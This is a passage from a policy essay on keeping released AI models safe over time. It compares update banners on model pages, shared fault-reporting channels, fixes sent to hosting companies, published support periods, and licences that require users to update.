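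But visitors learn from the banner only that a newer model exists, not that the old one is unsupported, let alone dangerous, so the site would need a second kind of notice. The banner also depends on the developer. In *Point to newer version*, a Hugging Face employee known as victor proposed one for an older DeepSeek model, and the change still had to be accepted before visitors could see it.

A safety notice on a model's page may never reach people who downloaded the model last year, because they may not visit the page again. Fine-tuned versions have their own pages, where the original developer can't post a notice. Hugging Face lets people record which model theirs came from, so it could copy the notice to every page that names the original. That would still miss versions whose makers didn't name the original, and all copies kept elsewhere.

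### A channel for safety notices

A shared channel could reach people who don't return to the page. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 systems for reporting AI faults and found that organisations that receive a report don't pass it on by default. Someone who finds a fault that affects five companies' models has to fill in five different forms. The paper's own system sends one report to several developers and public databases at once. It also collects the version of the model that had the fault and how the person accessed it, which developers said they need and most forms don't collect properly.

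The people running a model need to know about its faults, as do its developers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes centres that would label each fault report and forward it to subscribers, so that Meta, for example, could receive everything labelled "Llama 3.3". A company running a health app on Llama 3.3 could subscribe to the same label.

Somebody would have to pay staff to check the reports, remove duplicates and decide what to publish. Deciding what to publish is harder for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a public description of a way around the safeguards will help attackers for as long as unfixed copies remain in use. The channel also carries only information, not fixes, and it can't help a company that never subscribed or doesn't know which model it uses.

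### Fixes shared with hosting companies

Developers could send their fixes directly to the companies that run their models for others. There are few of these companies, they have engineers, and each can protect thousands of customers at once. In the dosage example, most of the benefit came from installing the add-on on these companies' servers.

The host would have to pay for testing and the extra computing, and deal with customers whose programs stopped working. Customers would also need a way to tell what had changed. Most hosts do this poorly. Of the seven that Abraham and Bucknall studied, only Together AI published the numerical precision at which it runs each model, a setting that can affect the answers. Replicate does give every version an identifier calculated from its contents, so customers can check whether they are still using the version they tested. But it also keeps old versions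 available, so customers could go on using the unfixed one without noticing.

Sharing fixes with hosts doesn't help people who run private copies. It also does little to stop deliberate misuse, because misusers can switch to a host without the filter or download the weights. But for accidental faults, it probably prevents more harm per dollar than anything else a developer can do after an open release.

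### A published support period for each model

When they release a model, developers could also announce how long they will fix serious safety faults in it. AWS already publishes similar commitments for models on Bedrock. Many have a date before which Amazon won't withdraw them, and once a model's retirement begins, customers have either six months or 45 days to stop using it. These commitments cover only the model's availability, whereas a developer offering a support period would commit to reading reports about the model and acting on the serious ones.

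For a hosted model, the natural support period is the whole time it is on sale. For an open-weight model, a developer might promise two years of fixes and a third year of warnings. The cost would depend on how many versions the developer supported at once, but a set period would limit it. Letting developers choose the period also answers much of the worry about discouraging open release, since a university group could promise six months of fixes, or none, and say so plainly.

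The proposal's main weakness is that it sets no minimum support period. A company could promise three months of support for a model that hospitals will use for five years. Hospitals could choose a different model if they compared support dates before building anything. After the period ends, people still running the model would be without regular support, as Windows XP users were after April 2014, though they would have had more warning than most owners of old models get now.

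### Licences that require users to update

Some developers once tried to shift the duty to users. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for the image model Stable Diffusion, required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version". According to the RAIL Initiative, which promotes such licences, the clause began as a safeguard for rare cases in which a model failed badly and a new version fixed the problem.

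Google's first Gemma terms, like Stable Diffusion's licence, required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, objected that a major benefit of running your own model is protection from updates that break "carefully tested prompts". Other users worried that they would have to pay for every update, even one that made the model worse. A later licence in the same family as Stable Diffusion's dropped the requirement, and it is also absent from Google's current terms for older Gemma models.

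*On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) proposed a narrower version. The developer could make users update, accept a new restriction or stop using the model, but only in good faith, to prevent harm or liability, and on the same terms for everyone. Anyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on the notice too. Users would get time to comply, such as 30 days. The proposal was partly a response to Microsoft's release of WizardLM 2. Microsoft published the model under an ordinary open-source licence, then deleted it because the company had skipped a test for toxic answers. By then other people had copied and reshared the model, and Microsoft couldn't withdraw their permission to use it.

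A licence like this would work best on companies with lawyers, such as the maker of the health app, but those users are the most likely to install a fix anyway. Criminals would ignore the licence, and a developer can't check private copies. Users would have to pay for the move to a new version, and some would avoid a model whose developer could withdraw permission to use it. But a developer that reserves the right to make people update can hardly argue that it gave up all control when it released the weights, and it can't demand an update unless it has made one.
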